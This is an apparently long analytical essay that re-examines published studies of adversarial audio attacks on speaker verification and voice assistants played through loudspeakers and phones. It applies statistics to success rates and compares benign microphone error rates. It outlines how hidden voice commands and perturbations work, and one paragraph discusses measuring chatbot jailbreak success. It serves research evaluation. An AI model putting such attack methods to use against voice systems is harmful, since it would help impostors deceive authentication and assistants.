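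Both effects are small compared with the effect of which models the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. Single-model attacks on XVec succeeded 7.4–12.2% of the time when computed on RawNet, 27.8–41.8% when computed on ResNet and 36.6–56.9% when computed on ECAPA. The ensemble attack succeeded 55.5% of the time with its worst device pair, nearly matching the best single-model attack with its best pair. Playback reduced the average success rates of the four ensemble transfer attacks by similar amounts in both datasets, 7 to 13 points in AdvSV and 6.4 to 12.5 points in AdvSV 2.0.

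### Attacks with a margin to spare

White-box attacks on ECAPA barely depended on the hardware. They succeeded every time as files and 99.7–100% of the time across the device pairs. The rates for ResNet and XVec never fell below 98.7%. The white-box attack on RawNet succeeded 98.9% of the time as a file, but only 17.2–31.9% over the air.

The size of the margin would explain why the same nine pairs could be harmless to one attack and ruinous to another. Let $m$ be the amount by which an attack file's score exceeds the threshold, and let $\Delta$ be the change in score caused by a device pair. The attack still works over the air if

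$$m + \Delta \ge 0$$

Suppose, with made-up figures, that one loudspeaker-phone pair lowers scores by 0.1 and another by 0.2. A file that starts 0.5 above the threshold is accepted through either pair, but one that starts 0.15 above it is accepted only through the first. A transfer attack produces many files whose success depends on the devices in this way, because the attacker cannot use the target model's scores to push them further above the threshold.

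Wang and colleagues ran their single-model attacks for a fixed number of steps, so the perturbation could keep growing after the model had accepted the voice. This probably pushed the scores on ECAPA, ResNet and XVec well above the acceptance threshold, but that is an inference, because the group published success rates and no scores. The scores could differ widely across the nine loudspeaker-phone pairs and still give a 100% success rate on each, as long as every score stayed above the threshold.

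*An Initial Investigation of Neural Replay Simulator for Over-the-Air Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), from the same laboratory, removed most of that margin by stopping each attack at its first success. Every file therefore worked digitally, but few can have scored far above the threshold. The researchers played the files on a mid-range Android phone and recorded them on a high-end iOS phone half a metre away. Even with white-box access, success fell to 90.8% for XVec, 67.4% for ECAPA and 53.1% for ResNet.

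AdvSV 2.0 fits this explanation less well. Its published algorithm also stops at the first success, yet the attack on ECAPA succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on every pair. The algorithm's steps were slightly larger than in the other experiment (0.0005 against 0.0004), which could push a file slightly further past the threshold. AdvSV 2.0 also used different speech and a shorter distance, and a phone's built-in loudspeaker may distort more than any of the three separate loudspeakers. Without the scores, we cannot tell which of these differences preserved the attack.

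### Whether dearer devices help the attack

Wang and colleagues conclude that high-end loudspeakers and phones give higher success rates than low-end ones. For loudspeakers, their data support this when the most expensive is compared with the cheapest. AdvSV has 16 combinations of transfer attack and target model, each recorded on three phones, which gives 48 comparisons between any two loudspeakers. The $300 loudspeaker outperformed the $50 one in 46 of them. Its advantage over the $90 loudspeaker was much smaller, with 32 wins, 13 losses and three ties.

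AdvSV 2.0 used loudspeakers at the same three prices, but they ranked differently. In the white-box attack on RawNet, without the neural network that the group later used to simulate playback, the $90 loudspeaker gave success rates of 48.3%, 28.6% and 38.9% on the three phones, from most expensive to cheapest. The $300 loudspeaker gave 39.2%, 21.6% and 31.0%, and the $50 one gave 34.1%, 27.5% and 32.5%. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* also gives figures for individual loudspeaker-phone pairs in two other attacks whose success rates left room for improvement, the ensemble transfer attacks on RawNet and ECAPA. Across the three attacks, the $90 loudspeaker gave a higher success rate than the $300 one in all nine comparisons, and the $50 loudspeaker gave a higher rate than the $300 one in five.

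If the group used the same three loudspeakers both times, the loudspeakers' acoustics cannot explain why their order changed. The speech and the perturbations were different, and the volume or the devices' positions may have been too. Sampling error is too small to explain the change, since each rate in AdvSV 2.0 comes from 5,669 attempts.

The rule about phones fails more clearly. When RawNet was the target, the $750 phone gave a lower success rate than the $310 phone in 21 of AdvSV's 24 comparisons. In AdvSV 2.0, the white-box attack on RawNet also succeeded less often through the $750 phone, averaging 25.9% compared with 34.1% through the $310 phone. But for transfer attacks on XVec, the $750 phone gave a higher success rate than the $310 phone in all 12 comparisons in AdvSV.

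These opposite rankings come partly from the very same audio, because the group recorded each attack once per pair and gave the recordings to all four models. Take the attacks computed on ECAPA and played through the $300 loudspeaker:

| Model judging the recordings | Recorded on the $750 phone | Recorded on the $310 phone |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet | 39.8% accepted | 46.6% accepted |
| XVec | 53.3% accepted | 47.6% accepted |

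The $310 phone must have preserved more of what RawNet responds to, and the $750 phone more of what XVec responds to. So no single ranking of these phones, by price or anything else, could predict how well an attack would work on every model.

A $750 phone costs more than a $310 phone largely because of its screen, camera and processor, and its microphone may have no flatter a frequency response and no less noise. Wang and colleagues name no brands or models, and the *AdvSV* project page lists the devices only as high, medium and low, or as iOS and two grades of Android. They don't report frequency response, self-noise or distortion, or say which recording app they used or what processing the phones applied. With only three phones, attack success would follow the order of price by chance one time in six.

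### Two explanations of RawNet's losses

RawNet takes the waveform itself as input and learns its own filters. The other three models, ECAPA, ResNet and XVec, take mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which compactly describe the energy in a short stretch of sound across frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. *Pushing the limits of raw waveform speaker recognition* (2022) introduced the version of RawNet used here and reports an equal error rate below 1% on the VoxCeleb1 test, so RawNet is not generally a weak model.

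In 2023 Wang and colleagues attributed RawNet's low success rates to the optimisation. They wrote that RawNet needed more than the 20 steps they had allowed every model. Its digital success rate was 98.9%, compared with 100% for the others, which gives this explanation some support. If many RawNet files had barely crossed the threshold by the last step, a small loss during playback would have pushed them back below it.

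The experiment that stopped at the first success counts against this as a full explanation. Each attack ran for as many steps as the model required, yet RawNet's over-the-air success rate was only 2.1%, compared with 53.1% for the next-lowest model. AdvSV 2.0 again allowed at most 20 steps, each only an eighth as large as in 2023, and every digital attack on RawNet succeeded. Over the air, the average success rate was 33.5%. More steps might still help if the attacker continued well past the threshold, but none of the three papers tested this. A test would require optimising the RawNet and ECAPA files to the same margin above their thresholds and playing both through the same devices.

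By 2025 the group had changed its explanation. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* argues that RawNet's learned front end, the first layers that process the waveform, is less robust to physical distortion than MFCCs are. This is plausible because MFCCs discard most of the waveform's fine timing. A perturbation computed through them therefore has to change the energy in whole frequency bands, and a loudspeaker and microphone pass on much of that change. A perturbation computed through RawNet can depend on the exact alignment of individual samples, which playback easily destroys.

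Research on ordinary speech indirectly supports this. *A study of the robustness of raw waveform based speaker embeddings* (2021) notes that waveform models were already known to perform worse in speech recognition and in separating mixed sounds when test recordings differ from the training data. *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness* (2026) compared pairs of models and found that the one given frequency-band energies always withstood distortions in time better than the one given the waveform. It suggests that pooling neighbouring frequencies and taking logarithms reduces the effect of such distortions. Neither study tested loudspeakers or attacks.

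Attacks computed on ECAPA and transferred to RawNet deceived it 54.9% of the time as files and 43.2% on average over the air, while RawNet's own white-box attacks fell from 98.9% to 22.6%. After playback, the ECAPA attacks were more effective against RawNet than the white-box attacks on all nine loudspeaker-phone pairs. In AdvSV 2.0, attacks computed on ECAPA lost almost the same amount against RawNet (12.6 points) as against XVec (12.5). Evidently, RawNet remains easy to deceive with played-back audio if the perturbation is robust enough, and it is the perturbations computed through RawNet's own front end that are fragile.

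This also weakens a third suggestion, from the paper on the first-success experiment, that learning features from the waveform may make RawNet "more robust to adversarial attacks". RawNet accepted all of that experiment's files digitally, and the ensemble transfer attack in AdvSV deceived it over the air more often than it deceived any of the other three models. A waveform model would protect mainly against attackers who had computed their perturbations on that model. The case for the front end also depends on RawNet alone, and its later layers differ from those of the other networks too.

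If RawNet's front end copes badly with physical distortion, genuine users should have trouble being verified too. Neither paper reports the results needed to check this, because both give equal error rates only for audio files that were never played through a loudspeaker. Wang and colleagues played unperturbed speech through all nine loudspeaker-phone pairs, but they used those recordings to test an attack detector and published no verification errors for them. Running the verification models on those recordings and reporting the false rejections for each pair would be enough to settle the question.

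## Three loudspeaker brands played to two voice assistants

Each success rate in the nine-pair experiment came from 4,368 attempts. Claims that an attack works on any hardware are often based on far fewer. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) claimed that their hidden commands, unlike earlier attacks, did not depend on particular devices.

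### A claim of hardware independence

The attack scrambles the fine timing of a spoken command, mainly by reversing pieces a few milliseconds long. This leaves the energy at each frequency nearly unchanged. Most recognisers work from that energy and still transcribe the command, while people hear noise. The sound should survive a change of devices because the command is the main signal, not a faint perturbation added to other speech. A dip in a loudspeaker's response should therefore harm it about as much as it harms ordinary speech.

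Abdullah and colleagues played their samples through an Audioengine A5 loudspeaker to a Behringer microphone about 30 cm away and sent the recordings to seven recognisers. DeepSpeech received 15 samples and the others received four each. The recognisers transcribed 35 of the 39 samples correctly. That figure slightly overstates their success, because Kaldi-DNN, an open-source recogniser, transcribed none of its first samples correctly, and its four successes came from less distorted replacements.

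These results show that the attack works on several recognisers through one device pair. Only a second test changed the hardware, using an iMac as the loudspeaker, a Nexus 6 phone as the microphone and Google's recogniser alone. The experiment also moved from a conference table to a lab cubicle, with white noise at 55 dB in the background. Abdullah and colleagues give no separate success rate for the second pair. The tests therefore support the claim that the attack does not need one particular loudspeaker and microphone, but they do not show that the success rate stays the same when the devices change.

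Their description of earlier work is too strong. They write that one earlier hidden-command attack works only through the loudspeaker used to create it, and that another, *CommanderSong* (2018), requires access to both the attacker's loudspeaker and the victim's hardware. They did not play either attack through other devices to check. The second attack, which hides commands in songs, did begin with noise recorded from one particular loudspeaker and microphone. The researchers recognised that this tied the attack to those devices, and replaced the recorded noise with random noise. They then played two commands through three loudspeakers to an iPhone 6S at 1.5 m:

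| Loudspeaker | Credit card payment command | Phone call command |
|---|---|---|
| JBL Clip 2 | 90% | 96% |
| ASUS laptop | 82% | 60% |
| SENMATE broadcast unit | 72% | 70% |

The percentages appear to be shares of words recognised, the measure *CommanderSong* defines for its digital test, rather than strict attack success rates. The JBL did best on both commands, but the order of the other two loudspeakers differed between commands. This attack was hardware-independent before Abdullah and colleagues published theirs, if that means working through several loudspeakers, but neither paper demonstrates an attack that works equally well through all of them.

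### Seven samples in each condition

*ALIF* offers a fuller comparison. Its attack distorts a text-to-speech system's internal representation of a command before turning it into sound. The result is closer to badly garbled speech than to speech with an added perturbation, but several of the paper's reviewers found the samples easy to understand.

The researchers played the samples through Edifier, Marshall and JBL loudspeakers to two voice assistants, a third-generation Amazon Echo Dot and Microsoft's Cortana on a Lenovo laptop. They tested in a bedroom and a meeting room at distances of 15, 30, 50, 100 and 200 cm, which gives 60 conditions with seven samples each. These appear to be the samples that had already worked as files, out of ten commands attempted for the Echo and twelve commands and sentences for Cortana. A result of 7/7 therefore means that playback caused no losses, not that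 the attack can produce every command.

ALIF concludes that the three loudspeakers performed similarly, except for the JBL in the meeting room. Adding up the two assistants' results gives these totals:

| Room | Loudspeaker | 15–50 cm | 1–2 m | All distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | Edifier | 27/42 | 16/28 | 43/70 (61%) |
| Bedroom | Marshall | 32/42 | 12/28 | 44/70 (63%) |
| Bedroom | JBL | 25/42 | 15/28 | 40/70 (57%) |
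| Meeting room | Edifier | 32/42 | 9/28 | 41/70 (59%) |
| Meeting room | Marshall | 32/42 | 4/28 | 36/70 (51%) |
| Meeting room | JBL | 13/42 | 5/28 | 18/70 (26%) |

The totals fit ALIF's conclusion fairly well, but individual conditions are much less reliable. At 15 cm in the bedroom, for instance, the Echo accepted four of seven samples from the Edifier (57%) and six of seven from the Marshall (86%), a difference of only two samples.

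### How much seven trials can show

A confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for small numbers of trials:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

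Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ the number of trials and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the Edifier, $\hat p = 4/7 = 0.571$ and $n = 7$, so

$$\frac{0.571 + 0.274 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.0350 + 0.0196}}{1.549} = 0.546 \pm 0.296$$

The interval runs from 25% to 84%. For the Marshall's 6/7, it runs from 49% to 97%. The intervals overlap from 49% to 84%, so the loudspeakers could easily have the same underlying rate. If the ten successes and four failures were assigned at random, seven results to each loudspeaker, the two would differ by at least two successes 56% of the time. Reliably detecting a difference between true rates of 57% and 86% would take roughly 35 independent samples per loudspeaker.

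Perfect scores are uncertain too. Cortana accepted all seven samples from the Marshall at 15 cm in the bedroom, but the interval for 7/7 is 65–100%. The interval for 4/4 is 51–100%, so even if Google's recogniser had transcribed one sample of each of the four phrases correctly through the iMac and the Nexus 6, the true success rate could have been little better than half.

Adding up conditions narrows the intervals, but not as much as the totals suggest. Each total of 70 comes from only 14 samples, seven per assistant, played at five distances. A sample that fails at 50 cm will probably fail at 1 m as well, so the second result adds less than a fresh trial would. A standard correction estimates the equivalent number of independent trials:

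$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of times each sample appears and $\rho$ is the correlation between its results. ALIF does not report results by command, so $\rho$ is unknown. If it were 0.5, the 70 trials would be worth about 23. In the meeting room, the JBL's interval would then widen from 17–37% to 12–46%, and the Marshall's from 40–63% to 32–70%.

Those wider intervals overlap, but they don't account for the researchers playing the same samples through every loudspeaker, which means a difficult command counts against all three. In the meeting room, the JBL did worse than the Edifier in nine of the ten combinations of assistant and distance, and equally well in the tenth. It did worse than the Marshall in seven, equally well in one, and better in two, both at 2 m, where no sample worked through the Marshall. In the bedroom, the JBL did better than the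 Edifier in three combinations, worse in three and equally well in four. The JBL's poor result in the meeting room is therefore unlikely to be due to just a few unlucky trials.

### The JBL in one room

When the effect of a loudspeaker depends on the room, statisticians call it an interaction. If the two effects simply added up, as those of loudspeaker and phone nearly did in the attack on XVec, all three loudspeakers would have lost about the same amount in the meeting room. The Edifier and the Marshall lost 3 and 11 percentage points, an average of 7, while the JBL lost 31. The interaction is the extra loss:

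$$31.4 - 7.1 = 24.3 \text{ points}$$

Even if all the trials were independent, the 95% interval for this extra loss would be about 5 to 44 points. An interaction is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

Loudness is one possible cause. At 15 cm in the meeting room, the JBL was between 2.5 and 4.9 dB quieter than the other two loudspeakers, according to the sound levels that ALIF lists for each condition. In the bedroom, it was only 0.7 to 2.6 dB quieter. But the other loudspeakers did much better at even lower levels:

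| In the meeting room | Sound level | Samples accepted |
|---|---|---|
| JBL at 15 cm | 71–72 dB | 6/14 |
| Edifier and Marshall at 30 cm | 68–71 dB | 23/28 |
| Edifier and Marshall at 50 cm | 63–66 dB | 20/28 |

At 30 cm, the JBL was closer to the assistants than the other two loudspeakers and louder when its sound reached them, but its samples succeeded about half as often. At 50 cm, its level was within 1 dB of the Marshall's, but the assistants accepted four of its 14 samples and nine of the Marshall's. A difference in volume can explain at most a small part of the JBL's lower success rate.

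ALIF suggests that stronger reverberation in the meeting room reduced success at 1 m and beyond. This is plausible because the attack adds white noise when creating its samples but does not simulate echoes. The totals for 1–2 m also fit this explanation, with seven fewer successes for the Edifier, eight for the Marshall and ten for the JBL.

Reverberation explains the JBL's drop in the meeting room less well, because most of the drop came at short range, where direct sound normally dominates. Between 15 and 50 cm, the JBL fell from 25 successes in the bedroom to 13 in the meeting room, while the Marshall had 32 in both rooms and the Edifier had five more in the meeting room. Reflections could still interfere if a loudspeaker spreads its sound widely, because it would send more sound towards a nearby table or wall than a more directional one aimed at the microphone. ALIF does not report how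 each loudspeaker spreads its sound, where it stood or which way it faced.

Something about that session could also be responsible, such as a badly placed loudspeaker or a changed sound setting. ALIF reports one set of results per room and tested only one JBL model, the Pulse5. Repeating the session on another day would show whether the effect is stable, and testing a second Pulse5 would show whether a faulty unit caused it. A control using the same commands in ordinary speech would be the most useful addition, because the JBL or its position may have been bad for all speech.

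### The Echo Dot and Cortana

In the bedroom, the number of accepted samples varied more between the assistants than between the loudspeakers. Across all three loudspeakers, the Echo accepted 48 of 105 samples there and Cortana accepted 79. In the meeting room, the Echo accepted nearly as many (43), but Cortana accepted far fewer (52).

The microphones could have affected the result, but so could several other differences between the Echo and Cortana tests. Abdullah and colleagues describe devices with Amazon's Alexa assistant as having arrays of high-quality microphones that pick up sound from many angles, and beamforming with such an array could reduce echoes. The Echo and the laptop running Cortana also process sound differently and pass it to different recognisers. ALIF created one set of attack samples using Amazon's online speech recognition service and the other using Microsoft's.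 A laptop fed the loudspeaker in the Echo tests, and a phone fed it in the Cortana tests, at least when the researchers used the Marshall.

Another experiment in the same paper holds the microphone constant. The researchers recorded samples with an ordinary USB microphone, 15 cm from the Marshall in the bedroom, and sent the recordings to both companies' online services. They used 14 settings of the attack. Adding these up gives the share of samples that still worked after playback, out of those that had worked as files:

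| Listener | Samples that survived playback | Plays allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon service, USB microphone | 113/142 (80%) | 3 |
| Microsoft service, USB microphone | 80/96 (83%) | 3 |
| Echo Dot | 72/115 (63%) | 10 |
| Cortana on the laptop | 75/96 (78%) | 10 |

With the same microphone, the two services performed almost equally. The Echo did much worse than Amazon's online service, even though each sample had ten chances to succeed on the Echo and only three on the online service. This suggests that the cause is in the Echo, but it could be the microphones, the processing or a recogniser that differs from the online one. ALIF assumes that each company's assistant and online service use similar recognisers, which an outsider cannot verify. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the Echo tests left out two sentences that the assistant could not respond to.

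The ranking of the assistants may not hold for other commands either. ALIF later tested 20 more commands with the same attack settings as the loudspeaker comparison. This time 19 worked on the Echo and only ten on Cortana. A researcher with only these later results could have concluded that the Echo's microphones were more vulnerable.

### Success in any of ten plays

ALIF counts a command as successful against an assistant if any of ten plays works. It states this rule for its main test of the assistants and does not repeat it for the loudspeaker comparison. The results for the Marshall at 15 cm in the bedroom match the main test, however, so the rule probably applies to both. If every play has the same independent probability $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $k$ plays is

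$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Success rate for one play | Any of three plays | Any of ten plays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 60% | 94% | more than 99.9% |

If a sample counts as a success when any of ten plays works, similar scores are weak evidence that two loudspeakers are equally good. Suppose a sample works 60% of the time through one loudspeaker and 30% of the time through another. Enough single-play trials would show a clear difference, but with ten plays both rates are close to 100%. At low rates, the rule widens the gap, turning rates of 5% and 10% into 40% and 65%.

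The formula cannot convert ALIF's figures back into success rates for one play, because some commands are much easier to get through than others. If ten commands each work on 10% of plays, about 65% of them will succeed at least once in ten plays. If one command always works and the other nine never do, the average per play is still 10%, but only 10% of the commands will succeed in ten plays. A device could therefore change the score without changing the average, by making the same commands fail less consistently.

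The same problem arises in tests of chatbots. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined attack success rates for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. With 100 prompts, the average success rate for single attempts stayed mostly flat as they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, but the distribution of success rates across prompts changed considerably. They argue that a rate for single attempts and a rate for the best of several estimate different quantities. Comparing them is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

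An attacker who can repeat a sound unnoticed may care only whether one play succeeds, so counting a command as successful if any of ten plays works is a reasonable way to estimate that risk. The number of successful plays would be more informative for comparing loudspeakers. If the ten-play rule applied, ALIF reduced up to 70 plays in each condition to a score out of seven. Publishing the number of successful plays for each command would show whether a loudspeaker made the attack less reliable or stopped certain commands altogether.

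## Ordinary speech recorded by different microphones

The main device comparisons so far lack error rates for ordinary speech. Researchers who work on everyday speech recognition have measured these rates, usually for reasons unrelated to attacks, by recording the same speech on several microphones and counting the model's errors for each.

### Three microphones and one recogniser

Mathur, Isopoussu and colleagues (2020), in *Mic2Mic*, replayed 5.4 hours of English speech from 40 talkers to three microphones at once, without background noise. They transcribed the recordings with a version of DeepSpeech that had a word error rate of 6.5% on the original files.

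| Microphone | Price | Capsules | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSpeaker | $80 | 7 | 23.49% |
| PlugUSB | $5 | 1 | 26.10% |
| Matrix Voice | $55 | 7 | 41.13% |

The microphones recorded the same sound at the same time, so almost all of the 17.6-point spread must come from the microphones and their built-in processing. Even with the best microphone, playback raised the error 17 points above the error on the files. Price was again a poor predictor of performance, since the $5 microphone nearly matched the $80 one and easily beat the $55 one.

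It would be easy to conclude that the Matrix Voice is a bad microphone. A second experiment in the same paper suggests otherwise. Mathur and colleagues trained a small model to recognise 12 spoken keywords, using recordings from one microphone at a time, and tested each version on all three:

| Trained on | Accuracy on Matrix Voice | Accuracy on ReSpeaker | Accuracy on PlugUSB |
|---|---|---|---|
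| Matrix Voice | 78.8% | 66.4% | 72.1% |
| ReSpeaker | 66.5% | 81.0% | 73.2% |
| PlugUSB | 75.8% | 76.1% | 82.3% |

Accuracy varied by only 3.5 points across the three microphones when the same one was used for training and testing, but it fell by 6 to 15 points when the test microphone was different. Most of the loss therefore came from the mismatch between training and test recordings, and any of the three microphones could appear to be the worst if the developer had trained on another.

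### Unfamiliar sound and lost sound

A larger experiment puts a rough figure on how much of a microphone's penalty training can remove. Mathur, Kawsar and colleagues (2020), in *Libri-Adapt*, played 100 hours of US English through a JBL LSR305 studio loudspeaker to six microphones 15 cm away in a quiet room. They fine-tuned a separate copy of DeepSpeech on each microphone's recordings, then tested every copy on every microphone. These are the word error rates (the averages are added here):

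| Microphone under test | Model trained on the same microphone | Models trained on the other five, average | Lowest and highest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shure MV5 | 10.2% | 12.7% | 11.6–13.1% |
| PlayStation Eye | 11.4% | 14.9% | 13.7–16.5% |
| USB microphone | 11.4% | 14.6% | 13.3–15.4% |
| Nexus 6 phone | 12.3% | 13.2% | 12.0–15.3% |
| ReSpeaker | 12.7% | 15.6% | 14.5–16.1% |
| Matrix Voice | 13.1% | 24.8% | 20.6–28.0% |

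Mismatch worsened results by an average of 1 to 3.5 points for five of the microphones and nearly 12 points for the Matrix Voice. Training can't restore sound that a microphone failed to pick up, so those 12 points must come from the model not having been trained on Matrix Voice recordings. The 2.9 points that still separate the Matrix Voice from the Shure after training are a better estimate of the permanent loss from the hardware.

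The mismatch was also lopsided. Models trained on the other microphones averaged 24.8% on the Matrix Voice, but the model trained on the Matrix Voice averaged 13.8% on the others. The likely reason is that recordings from the Matrix Voice have little energy at high frequencies, as the spectrograms in *Mic2Mic* show. A model trained on these recordings learns to do without high frequencies and can still manage when they are present, whereas a model that has learned to rely on them makes errors when they are missing. Mathur and colleagues could not tell whether the capsules failed to pick up the high frequencies or the device's software filtered them out.

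Changing the microphone raised the error rate less than adding moderate noise did. With the USB microphone used throughout, adding rain noise 20 dB below the speech raised the error rate of the model trained on clean recordings from 11.7% to 30.3%, which was higher than the rate after any change of microphone.

### What varied training leaves unrepaired

Training on more than one microphone did not remove the problem in the keyword test. A model trained on the Matrix Voice and the PlugUSB together was still 10 points less accurate on the ReSpeaker than on familiar microphones. The model was trained on only two microphones, so this result is weak evidence about training on hundreds.

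Mathur and colleagues trained a neural network to correct the sound before it reached the keyword model. The network converts spectrograms from one microphone into spectrograms resembling another's, and they trained it on less than 20 minutes of unlabelled speech. For a keyword model trained on Matrix Voice recordings and tested on ReSpeaker recordings, this raised accuracy from 66.4% to 75.5%, recovering 73% of the accuracy lost by changing microphones. An older method, which retrains the keyword model on speech altered to include the measured difference between the two microphones' responses, reached 70.8% and recovered 36%. The network also did better than directly correcting each test recording for the difference in frequency response.

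If a fixed difference in frequency response were the only problem, measuring and undoing it should have worked about as well as the neural network did. Noise and processing that changes with the signal are plausible other causes, although the simpler methods could also have done worse because the measurement was imprecise.

### A current recogniser on three devices

DeepSpeech's successors are trained on far more varied audio. OpenAI trained Whisper, an open recogniser, on about 680,000 hours of recordings from the internet, which must have been made with many different microphones. Its error rate can still change substantially with the recording device.

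Sinhamahapatra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MUSCAT*, recorded six conversations about scientific papers, about 65 minutes in all. One person spoke English and the other German, Turkish, Chinese or Vietnamese. A Meeting Owl 3 conference camera and a ReSpeaker array stood roughly midway between the talkers, and one talker wore Meta's Aria smart glasses, which have microphones of their own. All three devices recorded at once. Whisper's word error rates depended on the device and on how the audio was cut into segments:

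| Method of segmentation | Aria glasses | Meeting Owl 3 | ReSpeaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 12.12% | 12.98% | 18.65% |
| PyanNet (automatic) | 23.19% | 22.78% | 21.89% |
| SHAS (automatic) | 27.46% | 31.16% | 28.16% |

The glasses were much closer to their wearer than to the other talker, so their results reflect distance as well as hardware. The Owl and the ReSpeaker make a fairer comparison. With segments cut by hand, the ReSpeaker's error was 5.7 points higher than the Owl's, a larger increase than mismatch caused for most of the microphones in *Libri-Adapt*.

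With automatic segmentation, the ReSpeaker did better than the Owl. The automatic methods often put two languages into one segment, and Whisper then translated some passages and skipped others. There were so many of these errors that they hid the difference between the microphones. A researcher who tested only the complete automatic system could have concluded that the ReSpeaker was the better device.

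The gap also varied between talkers. For the one English talker who wore the glasses, Whisper's error was 21.21% through the Owl and 39.06% through the ReSpeaker. For the other English talkers it was 8.15% and 12.19%, and for the Vietnamese talker the ReSpeaker did slightly better. Eleven people are too few to establish how much worse the ReSpeaker is, but the differences between them show that comparing devices with a single talker can be badly misleading.

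### Noise and built-in processing

Microphone self-noise can hardly explain the results in *Libri-Adapt*, since the loudspeaker was only 15 cm away, but it could matter across a table. Speech that measures 65 dB SPL at 30 cm falls to about 53 dB at 1.2 m if the direct sound dominates, because the level drops 6 dB with each doubling of distance. That is only 17 dB above the hiss of the noisiest early MEMS capsules, and rain noise 20 dB below the speech nearly tripled DeepSpeech's errors. In most rooms, however, background noise would mask the hiss.

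The effect of a microphone's built-in processing is harder to judge. The manufacturers of the Matrix Voice and the ReSpeaker both advertise beamforming and some form of noise reduction, which should help a human listener but may not help a speech recogniser. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025), a study of medical speech recognition, tested the effect of cleaning noisy speech with enhancement software before transcription. At one level of artificial hiss, the enhancement raised a variant of the word error rate for Google's Gemini from 11% to 58%. The paper suggests that recognisers like Whisper have already learned to cope with noise, so enhancement may only remove faint cues they use. It suggests that enhancement may also leave artefacts that people don't notice but that never occurred in the recognisers' training data.

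Enhancement sometimes helps. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) cites a noise remover that cut the word error rate by over 30% in relative terms on CHiME-4, a standard test with noisy speech. Both papers concern separate software rather than the processing inside a phone, but they make it unsafe to assume that a device with more noise suppression will have a lower benign error.

Researchers could separate these causes with a technique from research on voice disorders. *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection* (2026) convolves the same speech with the impulse response of each of 20 smartphone models from ten manufacturers, recorded in an anechoic chamber. This reproduces only a phone's linear filtering. If a recogniser made many more errors on a phone's real recordings than on the simulated ones, and the room and volume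 did not explain the difference, the extra errors would probably come from noise, distortion or processing.

### Speaker verification across devices

A person may enrol in a speaker verification system with one phone and return later with another. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that changing the microphone can shift both the list of numbers that describes the voice and the resulting similarity scores.

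*A Multi Purpose and Large Scale Speech Corpus in Persian and English* (2019) describes speech that people recorded on their own phones. In this corpus, genuine users are hardest to accept when they have changed phones, and impostors are hardest to reject when they use the same phone model as the enrolled person. Part of the score evidently reflects the phone, so an attack recorded on the model the victim enrolled with would probably benefit from the match, however good or bad its perturbation is.

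*Prosodic-Enhanced Siamese Convolutional Neural Networks for Cross-Device Text-Independent Speaker Verification* (2018) reports a small comparison in which the equal error rate was 7.12% when both recordings came from the same type of microphone. It rose to 11.32% when one came from a digital recorder and to 12.47% when one came from a phone. This increase of 4 to 5 points occurred even though the network had a separate branch for each device, with its own trained weights.

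Later models have much lower error rates on standard tests, but they still perform poorly when the device changes. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public models on 26 sets of trials. Two of the sets, with 252,000 comparisons, involve a change of device or channel. This is one of four difficult conditions, along with short recordings, overlapping talkers and distance, with average equal error rates between 15.49% and 17.58%. By comparison, a recent system scored 0.14% on the most widely used VoxCeleb test.

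Most of that difference may come from factors other than the microphones. Shangguan and colleagues warn that their groups do not isolate causes, because a collection recorded on different devices may also differ in language, distance and noise. The 3D-Speaker collection supplies one of the two device sets, and *3D-Speaker-Toolkit* (2024) attributes the collection's higher error rates to a combination of devices, distances and dialects.

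The results by model suggest that training data matters here too. A model trained on 3D-Speaker ranked twelfth of 18 overall but did relatively well when devices or distances changed. Of two models from the same family, the one trained on Chinese speech had a lower equal error rate on the device trials than the one trained on VoxCeleb (14.5% against 17.9%), but a much higher one with noise and echoes (23.5% against 6.5%). Training that helps with new devices may therefore not help in other conditions, though the two models differ in more than their training data.

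### Subtracting the errors that were already there

These error rates on ordinary speech are large enough to mislead anyone comparing attacks across devices. In *Libri-Adapt*, a model trained on the ReSpeaker got 13% of words wrong through the Nexus 6 and 28% through the Matrix Voice, with no attacker present. An attack test on those two microphones would have started with error rates 15 percentage points apart.

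The remedy is to play the same sentences without the attack, through the same device pair and at the same volume and distance, and subtract:

$$\text{added error} = \text{WER}_{\text{attacked}} - \text{WER}_{\text{benign}}$$

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes an untargeted feature-vocoder attack, which converts speech into a speech model's internal features, shifts them slightly and turns them back into sound with a vocoder, a neural network that generates audio. The paper reports playback error rates of 7.45% for clean speech and 78.23% for attacked speech, so the attack added 70.8 points, or about 90% of the error rate for attacked speech.

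Rebuilding speech with a vocoder could cause errors, and the playback test has no control for that. A digital test in the same paper makes this explanation unlikely. When the researchers followed the same steps without the part of the optimisation that seeks errors, the rate was only 6.6%. The playback figures pool all the smartphones, so they cannot show whether the effect varies by phone.

For comparing devices, the subtraction can reverse the ranking. The following figures are invented:

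| Invented example | Benign error | Attacked error | Added error | Share of correct words lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 5% | 45% | 40 points | 42% |
| Pair B | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 29% |

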